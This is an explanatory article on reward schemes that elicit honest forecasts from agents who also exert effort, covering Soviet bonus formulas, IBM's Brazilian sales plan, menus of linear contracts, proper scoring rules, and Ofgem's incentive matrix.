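# Reward designs that elicit honest self-assessment from agents who also exert effort

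## Why is it hard to reward good work and an honest forecast of it at the same time?

Many jobs require someone both to do the work well and to say how well it will turn out. A sales manager wants orders and a forecast of orders. A central planner wants output from a factory and a figure for the plan, and the developer of a language model wants right answers and a fair estimate of how likely each one is to be right. A self-assessment is an agent's report about its own performance, which can be a target, a forecast or a probability of success. Rewarding either the work or the self-assessment can spoil the other. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have looked for reward schemes that secure both. The Soviet Union tried one in its factories in the 1970s, and IBM tried another in its Brazilian sales force.

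*Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Fangruo Chen, 2005) models a salesperson who works a territory that nobody else at the firm knows. Sales depend on the state of the market, the salesperson's effort, and luck. The firm is the *principal*, which sets the reward, and the salesperson is the *agent*, who reports and does the work. *Effort* is work that the agent finds burdensome, that improves the outcome, and that the principal cannot observe directly. This situation combines two problems that economists usually treat separately. In *moral hazard*, the agent withholds unobserved effort unless the reward makes it worthwhile. In *adverse selection*, the agent knows something before signing the contract, here the state of the territory, and can gain by hiding it.

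### Three pay plans

An invented example shows how the two problems combine. A salesperson who coasts gets 80 orders a year in a strong territory and 60 in a weak one. Working hard adds 20 orders in either, but the time and fatigue are as bad for the salesperson as losing $1,000. So 80 orders could come from hard work in a weak territory or from coasting in a strong one. Suppose the territory is strong and, for now, that luck plays no part. A salesperson who plans to work hard would then honestly forecast 100 orders.

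Firms like quotas because they can adjust them for each territory. Good selling in a bad market may still produce few orders, as Chen points out, so it seems fair to measure people against what their territory could yield. But only the salesperson knows that figure. Suppose the firm asks for a forecast, makes it the quota, and pays $100 for every order above it. An honest forecast of 100 followed by hard work earns no bonus and leaves the salesperson $1,000 worse off. A forecast of 60, the lowest the firm would believe, and the same hard work earn $4,000. A colleague in a weak territory also forecasts 60, so both work hard but the firm learns nothing about either territory. If the bonus were a lump sum for reaching the quota, the firm would lose the effort too, because a salesperson in a strong territory could get 60 orders without working hard.

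The firm might instead pay for accuracy, offering $5,000 less $100 for every order by which sales miss the forecast in either direction. A salesperson who forecasts 100 orders and delivers them is left with $4,000 after the cost of effort. Forecasting 80 and making no extra effort leaves $5,000, as does forecasting 30 and turning customers away after the thirtieth order. When sales also depend on luck, stopping at the forecast is even better for the salesperson, because it removes the risk of a miss.

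Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, found the same problem in a model of software teams, where a manager forecasts how long a task will take and a worker then does it. Suppose the manager's score falls with the square of the forecast error, and the worker's score is twice the forecast time minus the actual time. For any given forecast, the worker scores more by finishing sooner. On a ten-day job, an honest forecast and prompt work give the worker 10 points and the manager full marks. But if the manager forecasts fifteen days and the worker deliberately takes fifteen, the worker gets 15 points and the manager still gets full marks.

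A plain commission of $100 per order avoids all this. Hard work brings in another $2,000 and costs $1,000, so the salesperson works hard whatever the territory. But the commission gives the salesperson no reason to forecast well, because a forecast of 60 leads to the same pay as a forecast of 100.

### What the forecast is for

The commission would be enough if the firm didn't need a forecast, but often it does. In Chen's model, the firm has to build its stock before the orders arrive, sell any surplus at a loss, and cover any shortfall with an expensive emergency run. Suppose a unit sells for $700, costs $400 to build in the ordinary way and $600 in an emergency, and sells for $250 as surplus. A firm that believes the low forecast of 60 and then receives 100 orders spends $8,000 more than if it had built all 100 units in the ordinary way. The 20 orders that came from hard work were worth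 only $6,000 before commission. If strong and weak territories are equally common, a firm that ignores the forecast does best to build 100 units, but it then loses $3,000 on surplus stock whenever the territory is weak.

*Paying People to Lie*, a 2003 article by the economist Michael Jensen, describes a real case at a large beverage company. The head of sales in one region forecast far too little demand so that the forecast would be easy to beat, and insisted that the figure was accurate. The operations staff believed it, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product over the holiday season.

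A principal also needs forecasts to decide whom to trust with a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine coding contracts, each worth $1 for success and minus $1 for failure. They chose tasks that a model had an even chance of being able to do. Taking every contract, or none, would break even on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents a contract. All the models overestimated their chances, even after failing at half the tasks they tried. Their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates, but the overestimates held down their profits. *LoMASA* (2026), a system that helps salespeople quote prices to business customers, uses such forecasts daily. It can pass a case from a fast model to a slow one, and finally to a human, if confidence falls below a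 threshold. Inflated confidence would keep the cases that most need a human from reaching one.

### Scoring a forecast

For someone who only forecasts, and has no hand in the result, the problem of honesty has a clean solution. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters were "hedging", that is, choosing forecasts to suit the scoring system when they believed something else. He proposed a score that leaves no room for it. In its modern form the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. (Brier added up the squares for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice as large.)

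Take an event whose true chance is 0.7. A forecaster who states the probability *r* expects a score of 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*².

- For a report of 0.5 this is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25.
- For a report of 0.7 it is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- For a report of 0.9 it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

The honest report does best. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster reports *r*, the expected Brier score, which is a penalty, is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *p*. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for a stated probability under which stating one's true probability gives the highest expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does as well. A fixed sum minus the Brier score is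 strictly proper. Using the absolute difference between report and outcome as the penalty may seem just as plausible, but it rewards exaggeration. When the true chance is 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain.

Forecasts can be taken at face value if they have good *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches the frequency of success, so that 70 per cent of the answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right. Brier's article contains an early check of calibration, on 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters put the chance at 80 per cent or more, it rained half the time. The usual summary figure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. If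 a model gives ten answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets seven right, and gives ten more with 60 per cent confidence and gets six right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1.

Paying directly for a low ECE would be a mistake, as Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) explain in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, because it can penalise honest forecasts. Suppose the true chances of a long series of events are scattered between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the events accumulate, even though the forecasts don't distinguish one event from another. A forecaster who knows each true chance and states it never repeats a number, so every forecast is a group of one with a success rate of either 0 or 1, and the ECE is one third or more. Sorting the forecasts into bins reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

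*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes another trick, which is possible when forecasts are made one after another. If it rained on 55 of the 100 days to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance of rain, the forecaster can give 50 per cent to ten more days that are certain to be dry. It will then have rained on exactly half of the 110 days, and the record will look perfect. Hartline and colleagues constructed a calibration measure that honest reports minimise, but it is for forecasts made in a single batch. For sequential forecasts, the 2026 paper proves that no sound measure of calibration can be exactly truthful. ECE is therefore useful for checking forecasts but unsafe as a basis for rewards.

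As Bacon and colleagues note, proper scoring rules typically assume that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. Contract theory deals with agents who influence the outcome but are not asked to predict it. The salesperson does both, as does anyone who states a probability of succeeding at a task and then attempts it. Under the Brier score, such a person could get a perfect result by forecasting certain failure and then failing on purpose. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, raise the same worry about firms that let employees bet on whether a product will be released successfully, since an employee who bets against the release has a reason to sabotage it. A similar problem arises even when the forecaster does not do the work. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers an adviser whose reward depends on accuracy, and who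 therefore gains by steering the principal towards whichever action has the most predictable result.

### Dropping the target

Jensen proposes cutting the link between pay and budget targets. Under the common bonus plan he objects to, pay stays flat until the manager reaches about 80 per cent of budget, jumps at that point, then rises with results until around 120 per cent, where it levels off. Each kink gives managers a reason to haggle over the budget beforehand and to shift results around afterwards. Managers at one maker of heavy equipment shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them there at great cost, to book the sales in the right quarter. Jensen would instead make pay rise in a straight line with results. A given result would then earn the same bonus whatever the budget was, so managers would have no monetary reason to lie about the budget, and he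 expects head office would get unbiased forecasts.

That last step is doubtful, because the straight line is the plain commission again, and it makes the salesperson indifferent between a true forecast and a false one. Even a small motive can then decide which one they give. Someone who fears running out of stock will forecast high, and someone who expects the firm to set harder terms next year will forecast low. Removing the money from targets does not remove every motive to lie either. Jensen cites a laboratory study by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues in which people who had come close to a goal lied about their results 48 per cent of the time when the goal carried a reward and 34.8 per cent of the time when it carried none. Among people told only to do their best, the figure was 14.8 per cent.

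Martin Weitzman had considered the same remedy in *The new Soviet incentive model* in 1976. He wrote that paying in a fixed relation to results might be all right where no coordination is necessary. But a planner who has to match one factory's output to another's needs must know roughly what each will produce. Too little of an intermediate good can be a disaster, and a surplus that nobody expected is practically worthless. Weitzman concluded that planners cannot avoid asking for targets, and turned to a bonus that pays most when the target and the result agree. Jensen's proposal suits a firm in which little depends on the forecast, unlike his own beverage company.

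A design that keeps the forecast must reward both honesty and effort. The true report has to earn the agent more, on average, than any other report, including a false one that the agent then makes true by slowing down. Extra work has to earn the agent more than enough to make up for the effort. Bacon and colleagues prove that some scoring rules reward accurate forecasts without ever rewarding delay, but they assume that salaries and promotions already favour hard work, or at least do not discourage it. If a salesperson would need $1,000 to make up for the effort of getting 20 more orders, those orders must earn the salesperson more than $1,000 extra.

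Finally, the scheme must not cost too much. An agent with a strong territory could claim it is weak, so honesty must pay at least as much as lying, and economists call the extra pay an *information rent*. Preventing sabotage can cost even more. Shi and colleagues show that a principal who consults *n* forecasters may, in the worst case, have to pay on the order of *n* times as much as one who ignores the risk of sabotage. In Chen's model, a firm that offers everyone the same commission overpays the people with strong territories. If strong and weak territories differ enough, such a firm does best to pay a flat salary and stop rewarding effort.

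## How can a bonus formula make the honest target the best-paid one?

In 1971 the Soviet government began moving its enterprises to a bonus formula that let managers choose their own plan targets. Until then, planners had set each target after consulting the manager, who benefited from claiming that prospects were poor. Under the new formula, managers who chose a higher target earned a larger bonus for meeting it. IBM's plan for its sales force in Brazil had the same structure. Both are *target-based bonuses*, which rise with the target the agent chooses and with the result, and which, for any given result, pay most when the target matches it.

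### Three stages and three rates

Weitzman reduces the Soviet scheme to a single measure of performance, such as output, and three stages.

1. The planners give the enterprise a tentative target and a tentative bonus for meeting it. They also announce three rates, α, β and γ.
2. The manager chooses a target, which may be higher or lower than the tentative one. Each unit added to the target adds β to the planned bonus, and each unit taken off removes β.
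3. When the results are in, the enterprise receives the planned bonus, plus α for every unit above the chosen target or minus γ for every unit below it.

Write *T*₀ and *B*₀ for the tentative target and bonus, *T* for the manager's own target and *y* for output. Then:

- if *y* is at least *T*, the bonus is *B*₀ + β(*T* − *T*₀) + α(*y* − *T*);
- if *y* is less than *T*, the bonus is *B*₀ + β(*T* − *T*₀) − γ(*T* − *y*).

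The scheme works only if 0 < α < β < γ. Published Soviet standards set α at least 30 per cent below β and γ at least 30 per cent above it. The examples here use the smallest margins allowed, with α = 0.7, β = 1 and γ = 1.3, in thousands of roubles per unit. The tentative target is 100 units and the tentative bonus is 100,000 roubles.

Suppose first that the manager knows the factory will make exactly 110 units. A target of 110 earns a bonus of 110,000 roubles. A target of 100 earns 100,000 plus 7,000 for the ten surplus units, and a target of 120 earns 120,000 minus 13,000 for the ten missing ones, so either lie earns 107,000. In general, setting the target *d* units too low loses β*d* from the planned bonus and recovers only α*d* for the surplus. Setting it *d* units too high gains β*d* but forfeits γ*d* for the shortfall. Since α < β < γ, either lie earns less than the honest target.

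The Soviet bonus can be rewritten as a commission on actual output, *B*₀ + β(*y* − *T*₀), minus a fine for any gap between output and the target. The fine is β − α for each unit above the target and γ − β for each unit below it. Because the fine for a surplus unit is smaller than the commission on it, an extra unit always raises the bonus, by 700 roubles above the target and by 1,300 below it. A manager therefore never gains by stopping production once the target is reached.

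### Choosing a target when output is uncertain

Managers seldom know their output in advance. Imagine one who is considering whether to add one more unit to the target. If output reaches the new target anyway, a unit that would have earned α as surplus now earns β, a gain of β − α. If output falls short, the planned bonus rises by β but the shortfall costs another γ, a loss of γ − β. Let *P* be the probability that output reaches the target. Adding a unit pays as long as *P*(β − α) is greater than (1 − *P*)(γ − β). *P* falls as the target rises, so the manager should stop where the two sides are equal, which is where

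*P* = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, this is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the best target is the median, the level that output is as likely to exceed as to miss.

Say that output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120 units. With a target of 100, the factory beats the target half the time, by 10 units on average, and misses it half the time by the same amount. The average bonus is 100 + ½ × 7 − ½ × 13 = 97 thousand roubles. The same sum for other targets gives these figures:

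| Target | Chance of meeting it | Average bonus (thousand roubles) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 94 |
| 90 | 75% | 96.25 |
| 100 | 50% | 97 |
| 110 | 25% | 96.25 |
| 120 | 0% | 94 |

The honest target pays the most, but only by a small margin. A manager who sets the target ten units too low gives up 750 roubles, less than 1 per cent of the bonus, and even the most cautious target costs only 3 per cent. The loss is small partly because the manager is uncertain about output. When the manager knew the output exactly, a ten-unit lie cost 3,000 roubles. So a fairly weak outside motive could outweigh the incentive to be honest.

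Planners could increase the reward for honesty by spreading the rates further apart. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1.9, the target of 100 would beat the targets of 80 and 120 by 9,000 roubles instead of 3,000. But the manager would have very little reason to exceed the target and would bear more risk. In the worst case, the bonus for a target of 100 would be 62,000 roubles, compared with 74,000 under the original rates.

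An honest target here reports a percentile of the manager's possible output, not an average. The two coincide in the example only because the spread of output is symmetrical. A factory with a four in five chance of making 100 units and a one in five chance of a breakdown that leaves it with 50 has an average output of 90, but its best target under the standard rates is 100. A planner who added up the targets of many such factories would expect 11 per cent more output than they produced. The targets are still informative, provided the planner reads them as percentiles.

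Planners can also elicit a different percentile by changing the rates. Raising γ to 1.6 would lower the best target in the example from 100 to about 93, which the factory would meet two times in three. A higher α, a lower β or a higher γ produces a more cautious target. *Incentive schemes for executive officers when forecasts matter* (Vergés-Jaime, 2010) develops a general two-stage scheme of this kind for managers below the chief executive, where head office likewise uses the parameters to steer their forecasting.

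Hildebrandt (1976), in *The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models*, noticed that the manager faces the same problem as a shopkeeper who has to choose how much to stock before seeing how many customers come. The target corresponds to the stock, and output corresponds to demand. The fine for a shortfall, γ − β, corresponds to the cost of holding an unsold item, and the fine for a surplus, β − α, to the cost of running out. Weitzman's formula for *P* is then the standard rule of inventory theory.

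### What caution does to the target

So far the manager has cared only about the average bonus, but most people also dislike risk. A risk-averse manager will choose a lower target because the manager is poorer when output falls short, so losing a rouble then hurts more than gaining one in a good year helps. As a rough illustration, if a rouble counted twice as much in a bad year, the manager would stop raising the target at *P* = 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the target would again be about 93.

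This limits what planners can learn from a target. A target of 93 might come from a cautious manager whose median output is 100 or from a bold one whose median is 93. Weitzman shows that unless planners know the manager's attitude to risk, they can conclude only that the chance of meeting the target is at least (γ − β)/(γ − α).

Chen gets a sharper result for salespeople by assuming that their dislike of a given gamble does not depend on how much they earn. The forecast then differs from expected sales by the same amount in strong and weak territories. If the strong territory is worth 20 more orders, its forecast is 20 higher, and the firm can tell the two apart exactly. Without the assumption, better-paid people might shade their forecasts by more or less than others. Steinar Ekern's 1979 comment on Weitzman's article shows that even the effect of changing a rate depends on how the manager's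 risk aversion varies with income.

### The IBM sales plan

Jacob Gonik described the Brazilian plan in 1978. As Chen formalises it, a salesperson submits a forecast and, if sales match it exactly, gets a fixed salary plus a commission of β per order. Each order above the forecast earns a lower rate, α, and each order below it reduces pay by a higher rate, γ. All three rates are positive and ranked as in the Soviet scheme. Replacing the fixed salary with *B*₀ − β*T*₀ turns this formula into the Soviet one. Chen keeps Gonik's structure but lets the firm choose the rates that suit it best. Mantrala and Raman had formalised the plan in 1990, focusing on how a salesperson would respond to it, and used that analysis to derive some guidelines for setting the rates.

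The table shows how the plan would treat the earlier salesperson in the strong territory, who can get 80 orders without extra effort or 100 at an effort cost of $1,000. The rates are $70, $100 and $130, and the fixed salary is left out.

| Forecast | Effort | Orders | Pay | Pay less cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | works hard | 100 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 80 | works hard | 100 | $9,400 | $8,400 |
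| 80 | coasts | 80 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 60 | works hard | 100 | $8,800 | $7,800 |
| 60 | coasts | 80 | $7,400 | $7,400 |
| 100 | coasts | 80 | $7,400 | $7,400 |

The agent's best choice is to forecast 100 and deliver it. A deliberately low forecast reduces the bonus, whether the agent works hard and beats it or eases off to match it.

Substituting *B*₀ − β*T*₀ for the salary also shows that the tentative target affects the size of the bonus but not the target the manager then chooses. If planners raise the tentative target by ten units and leave the tentative bonus alone, the factory in the earlier example loses 10,000 roubles whatever it does next. Managers therefore still have a reason to argue for a lower tentative target, even when they can no longer profit from understating their own. *Combining Company's Objectives and Forecast under the Soviet Incentive System* (Cheng, 2022) adapts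 Gonik's plan to clerks who collect unpaid bills, combining the company's objective, the clerk's forecast and the amount collected. Cheng regards setting the objective as the key to a good plan.

### Which rate drives effort?

Of the three rates in the formula, the middle one, $100, determines how hard people work. If each of the 20 extra orders in the sales example costs the salesperson $85 worth of effort, forecasting 100 and working hard leaves $8,300, compared with $8,000 from forecasting 80 and coasting. At $110 an order, working hard leaves only $7,800, so coasting is better. Working hard is the better choice only when the effort costs less than $100 an order. The $70 rate for surplus orders doesn't affect this choice, because a salesperson who intends to get more orders can forecast them and collect the full $100. The $130 rate doesn't affect it either, because a salesperson who intends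 to coast can avoid the fine by forecasting less.

Chen proves the general result in a model where sales are the sum of the territory's potential, the salesperson's effort *a*, and luck. The cost of effort is *a*²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. Let *z* be the amount by which the forecast exceeds expected sales. Actual sales then miss the forecast by luck minus *z*, and the fine for missing it depends on nothing else. Effort therefore matters to the salesperson only because it adds β*a* in commission and costs *a*²/2. The difference is largest when *a* = β, so the salesperson chooses the same effort in every territory, whatever the values of α and γ. The argument holds for any attitude to risk because luck does not affect β*a* − *a*²/2.

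The firm can therefore set β to get the effort it wants, then use α and γ to choose the percentile that the forecast represents. Hildebrandt found an early form of this result in 1976, for a Soviet manager who decides how much to spend on production. The manager keeps spending until the extra output, valued at β, no longer covers the enterprise's share of the extra cost. Both results assume that luck does not affect how much effort or spending adds to output. Hildebrandt calls this a strong assumption, since heavy spending may well go with greater uncertainty. Chen's result also requires effort to be equally productive in every territory. If an hour of selling brought in twice as many orders in a strong territory, people there would work harder under the same β.

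The timing of effort also matters. In Chen's model, the salesperson chooses a forecast and an effort level before chance affects the result. Weitzman considers a manager who can see a shortfall coming and make it up with extra effort, at a cost equivalent to γ′ per unit. If γ′ is less than γ, making up the shortfall is cheaper than paying the fine, so output never ends up below the target. The manager chooses the target by the same formula as before, with γ′ in place of γ.

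Suppose γ′ is 1.1 in the factory example. The formula gives 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, and the best target rises from 100 to 110. Ordinary effort would reach 110 in only one year in four, and in the other three the manager pushes the factory harder until it reaches the target. Planners can therefore rely on the target, but the gap between γ and α now affects how the manager behaves during the year. A manager who is behind will do extra work that costs up to 1,300 roubles a unit, while one who has been lucky and is past 110 will do it only if it costs less than 700. A salesperson who can watch the orders come in is in the same position, and Chen's separation no longer holds.

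### What should the rates be?

Weitzman argues that planners should set β in proportion to the value of an extra unit they knew was coming, α to the value of one that arrives unexpectedly, and γ to the cost of being one unit short without warning. He expected γ to be especially high for raw materials and basic components, because a shortage of these disrupts one factory after another. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set these coefficients.

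A firm that has to build stock can work out α, β and γ from its accounts. In the earlier stock example, an order that the firm expected is worth $300, the $700 price less the ordinary cost of $400. An unexpected order is worth $100, because the firm has to fill it with an emergency run at $600. If an expected order doesn't arrive, the firm loses a $700 sale but recovers $250 for the surplus unit, which leaves it $450 worse off. Setting α, β and γ at 100, 300 and 450 makes a risk-neutral salesperson choose a forecast with a 150/350, or 43 per cent, chance of being met. The firm should build that amount, since the standard inventory rule gives the same percentile from the same costs. The firm can therefore stock the right amount without knowing anything about the territory.

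Dividing all three rates by three would produce the same forecast, which depends only on their relative size, but less effort. At $100 an order, the salesperson would pass up orders that take $150 worth of effort to win, even though they are worth $300 to the firm. Weitzman says the rates should equal the full values when effort matters. But then the salesperson gets the whole margin on every order and bears all the risk. The firm can recover the money only by cutting the fixed salary, perhaps below zero, and a cautious person may refuse such a contract.

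Governments that buy complex equipment also benefit from accurate predictions of its performance, since they have to train maintenance crews before it arrives. American contracts for the moon programme rewarded suppliers for the performance they achieved, but Hildebrandt notes that no American contract had yet rewarded them for predicting it. He derives such a reward from the savings that a better prediction makes possible, and shows that its linear approximation is the Soviet formula. Weitzman suggests applying the formula to the cost of a project such as an experimental nuclear reactor. The contractor would estimate the cost at the outset and do best by estimating honestly.

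Planners could more simply fix the target themselves. Holmstrom (1982), in *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model*, compared fixed targets with targets that the enterprise may revise, and found that the right to revise generally gives better results. Part of the reason is that managers can keep the tentative target and be in the same position as under a fixed one, so they will revise it only if they expect to be better off. However, Holmstrom assumes that planners commit to the terms in advance. The Soviet rates were supposed to stay unchanged for five years, but the instructions allowed targets to be reassigned in extraordinary circumstances. If managers expect planners to use this year's target against them, their incentives change.

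### One incentive for every territory

The plan's simplicity has drawbacks even when the firm keeps its promises. The middle rate β is the same for everybody, so people in strong and weak territories have the same incentive to work, and the firm cannot adjust it after learning which territory is which. The firm gets a better forecast for its stock planning, but this does not reduce the information rent, which is the extra pay that comes with a good territory. In a weak territory, where hard work brings in 80 orders, an honest forecast leaves the salesperson with $7,000 after the cost of effort. In the strong territory it leaves $9,000. The $2,000 difference is the commission on 20 orders that the territory provided without any extra work, and a plain commission of $100 per order would have paid the same. To reduce the rent, the firm would have to offer a lower commission to those who report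 a weak territory. A menu of linear contracts can do this, and it yields a higher profit in Chen's numerical comparison.

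## Does a menu of simple contracts do better?

A *menu of linear contracts* lets salespeople choose among contracts that each pay a fixed sum plus a share of the result. Someone who expects many orders will accept a smaller fixed sum to get a larger share, while someone who expects few will prefer a larger fixed sum and a smaller share. The firm learns from each salesperson's choice what kind of territory they have.

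### Two contracts for two territories

The salesperson from the earlier examples can coast to 80 orders in a strong territory or 60 in a weak one. Suppose that each order is worth $100 to the firm before it pays the salesperson, and that one territory in three is strong. The salesperson doesn't mind risk and could earn $5,000 in another job. Each extra order takes more effort than the last. Winning *e* extra orders is as bad for the salesperson as losing 2.5*e*² dollars, so winning 20 is as bad as losing $1,000, as before. On a commission of *c* dollars per order, the salesperson will win *c*/5 extra orders and then stop, because the next one would take more than *c* dollars' worth of effort.

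The firm offers two contracts:

- **High share:** $100 per order, less a fixed charge of $3,000.
- **Low share:** $50 per order, plus a salary of $1,750.

The high-share contract works like a taxi lease, under which the driver pays a fee for the cab and keeps the fares.

| Territory | Contract | Orders | Pay | Pay less cost of effort | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High share | 100 | $7,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
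| Strong | Low share | 90 | $6,250 | $6,000 | $2,750 |
| Weak | High share | 80 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Weak | Low share | 70 | $5,250 | $5,000 | $1,750 |

In a weak territory, the low-share contract is worth $1,000 more to the salesperson. In a strong one, the two contracts are worth the same, and Chen assumes that an indifferent salesperson picks the one the firm intended. Lowering the fixed charge by a dollar would give the salesperson a reason to pick it.

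The information rent in a strong territory is now $1,000, half what it was under the plain commission or the target-based bonus.

### Why the firm weakens effort in weak territories

The menu achieves this saving by giving up profitable orders in weak territories. A salesperson there stops at 70 orders, although the next order would take only about $50 worth of effort and is worth $100 to the firm. The firm could get that order by offering $100 per order in weak territories too, with a fixed charge of $2,000. It would then make $2,000 on a weak territory instead of $1,750. But salespeople in strong territories would take the same contract and keep $7,000, and the firm would make $2,000 on each strong territory instead of $3,000. With two weak territories for every strong one, the lower commission costs the firm $500 in the weak territories and saves it $1,000 in the strong one.

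The best commission is $50, because cutting it further, to $40, would cost the firm $220 in the two weak territories and save only $200 in the strong one. The menu earns the firm $6,500 from the three territories. The best single contract, which pays everyone about $67 an order, earns $6,333, and a firm that could see which territories were strong would earn $8,000. These figures leave out what the firm saves by stocking the right amount once it knows whether a territory is strong or weak.

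Chen solves the problem in general, using the same cost of effort as in his analysis of Gonik's plan. A unit of orders is worth 1 to the firm, and a salesperson who receives a share *s* of the result wins *s* extra units. Let *S* be the share in the contract meant for strong territories and *W* the share in the one meant for weak territories. Let *q* be the proportion of strong territories, and *D* the gap in orders between a strong and a weak territory at equal effort.

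Salespeople in both kinds of territory must prefer their own contract to the other contract and to an outside job. That makes four conditions, but only two of them determine the fixed sums:

1. The low-share contract has to be just good enough for someone in a weak territory to sign.
2. The high-share contract has to be just good enough to stop someone in a strong territory from taking the low-share one.

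The other two conditions then hold as long as *S* is at least *W*. Someone in a strong territory who took the low-share contract would get *D* more orders than someone in a weak territory and would keep a share *W* of them, so the information rent is *WD*.

Now suppose the firm raises *W* a little. In weak territories, which make up 1 − *q* of the total, effort rises. Each extra unit is worth 1 and takes effort worth *W*, a net gain of 1 − *W*. In strong territories, which make up *q*, the rent rises by *D*. The best *W* balances the two:

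(1 − *q*)(1 − *W*) = *qD*, so *W* = 1 − *qD*/(1 − *q*).

If the formula gives a negative number, the firm sets *W* at zero and pays a flat salary. In the example, one unit is 20 orders, so *D* is 1, *q* is one third and *W* is one half. The share *S* does not affect anyone's rent, so the firm has no reason to reduce it and sets it at 1.

Risk lowers both shares. Where *k* is the salesperson's risk aversion multiplied by the variance of luck, Chen's formula divides both *S* and *W* by 1 + *k*. If *k* is 0.25, the shares in the example would fall from 100 and 50 per cent to 80 and 40 per cent.

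The firm must also leave each contract unchanged after a salesperson chooses it. A salesperson who chooses the low-share contract reveals that the territory is weak, and both sides would then gain from raising the commission to $100 and adjusting the fixed sum. But if salespeople in strong territories expected that offer, they would choose the low-share contract too and wait for it.

### How much does the menu gain?

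Chen compared the designs in 81 numerical examples. He combined three pairs of territories with three levels each of luck, risk aversion and production cost, and worked out the most profitable version of each design. The averages were as follows.

| Comparison | Average difference in profit |
|---|---|
| Gonik's plan over the best single linear contract | 3.97% |
| Menu of linear contracts over Gonik's plan | 4.27% |
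| Full information over the menu | 8.82% |

With full information, the firm would know what the territory is like and how hard the salesperson works. Under both Gonik's plan and the menu, the firm learns what the territory is like before it builds its stock, so the gap between the two comes entirely from pay and effort. The menu's lead was larger when territories differed more, and smaller when luck mattered more or the salesperson was more risk-averse.

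These averages come from rather extreme menus. In all 81 examples the two kinds of territory were equally common and at least one unit apart, which makes *W* zero, so the winning menu always paid a flat salary in weak territories and got no extra effort there. The examples don't show how a menu with a reduced but positive share would compare. Chen also warns that the percentages depend on the firm's operating costs, because higher costs shrink profit under every design and make the same dollar difference a larger percentage of it.

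Chen modifies Gonik's plan to produce different levels of effort by letting the pay for an accurate forecast rise along a curve. By making a forecast, the salesperson selects the straight-line contract tangent to the curve at that point. The same construction yields proper scoring rules. Salespeople in strong territories then choose steeper contracts and work harder. In Chen's preliminary calculations, this change closed little of the gap, apparently because it offers a whole range of contracts when the firm needs only two.

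Chen's main reservation about the menu is that it is hard to use with a real sales force, which has many territories, each of which may have more than two possible conditions. Gonik's plan requires one new number for each new territory, its quota, while a menu requires a share and a fixed sum for every condition the territory might be in, or 20 numbers if there are ten conditions. A short menu also gives the firm less information. In the example, anyone who could coast to 79 orders would choose the low-share contract, so the firm could not distinguish that territory from one with 60, as it could with a forecast.

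### Ofgem's matrix

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed the idea for regulated firms in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). In their model, the regulator can see what a company spends, but not how cheaply it could operate or how hard its managers try to save. A company with low costs chooses a contract that lets it keep most of what it saves, while one with high costs chooses a contract under which its customers bear most of any overspending.

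Ofgem, which regulates the companies that own Britain's gas pipes and power lines, used a menu of this kind, called the Information Quality Incentive (IQI), from 2005 to 2021. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) summarises how it worked. Because the companies are monopolies, Ofgem sets an allowance for each company's spending over several years. A company keeps a share of any underspend, called the incentive rate, and bears the same share of any overspend. Companies know their costs better than Ofgem does, so a company can profit by persuading Ofgem to set too high an allowance and then underspending it. Under the IQI, a company with a higher forecast received a lower incentive rate and a smaller upfront payment, or a penalty.

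The table shows part of the matrix for transmission companies from Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides. The entries are the company's total reward or loss, on a scale where Ofgem's own estimate of efficient costs is 100. If that estimate is £100 million, the entries are in millions of pounds.

| Actual spending | Forecast 100 (rate 50%) | Forecast 110 (rate 48%) | Forecast 120 (rate 45%) | Forecast 140 (rate 40%) |
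|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **2.50** | 2.38 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 110 | −2.50 | **−2.38** | −2.50 | −3.50 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | **−7.00** | −7.50 |
| 140 | −17.50 | −16.63 | −16.00 | **−15.50** |

In the column for a forecast of 120, the allowance is 105, because Ofgem gave its own estimate a weight of three quarters and the company's forecast a weight of one quarter. The incentive rate is 45 per cent and the upfront penalty is 0.25. If the company spends 100, it keeps 45 per cent of the 5 it saved, or 2.25, which leaves 2.00 after the penalty. If it spends 120, it bears 45 per cent of the 15 it overspent, or 6.75, and loses 7.00 including the penalty. Each column is thus a linear contract in which spending one unit less always improves the company's position by the incentive rate.

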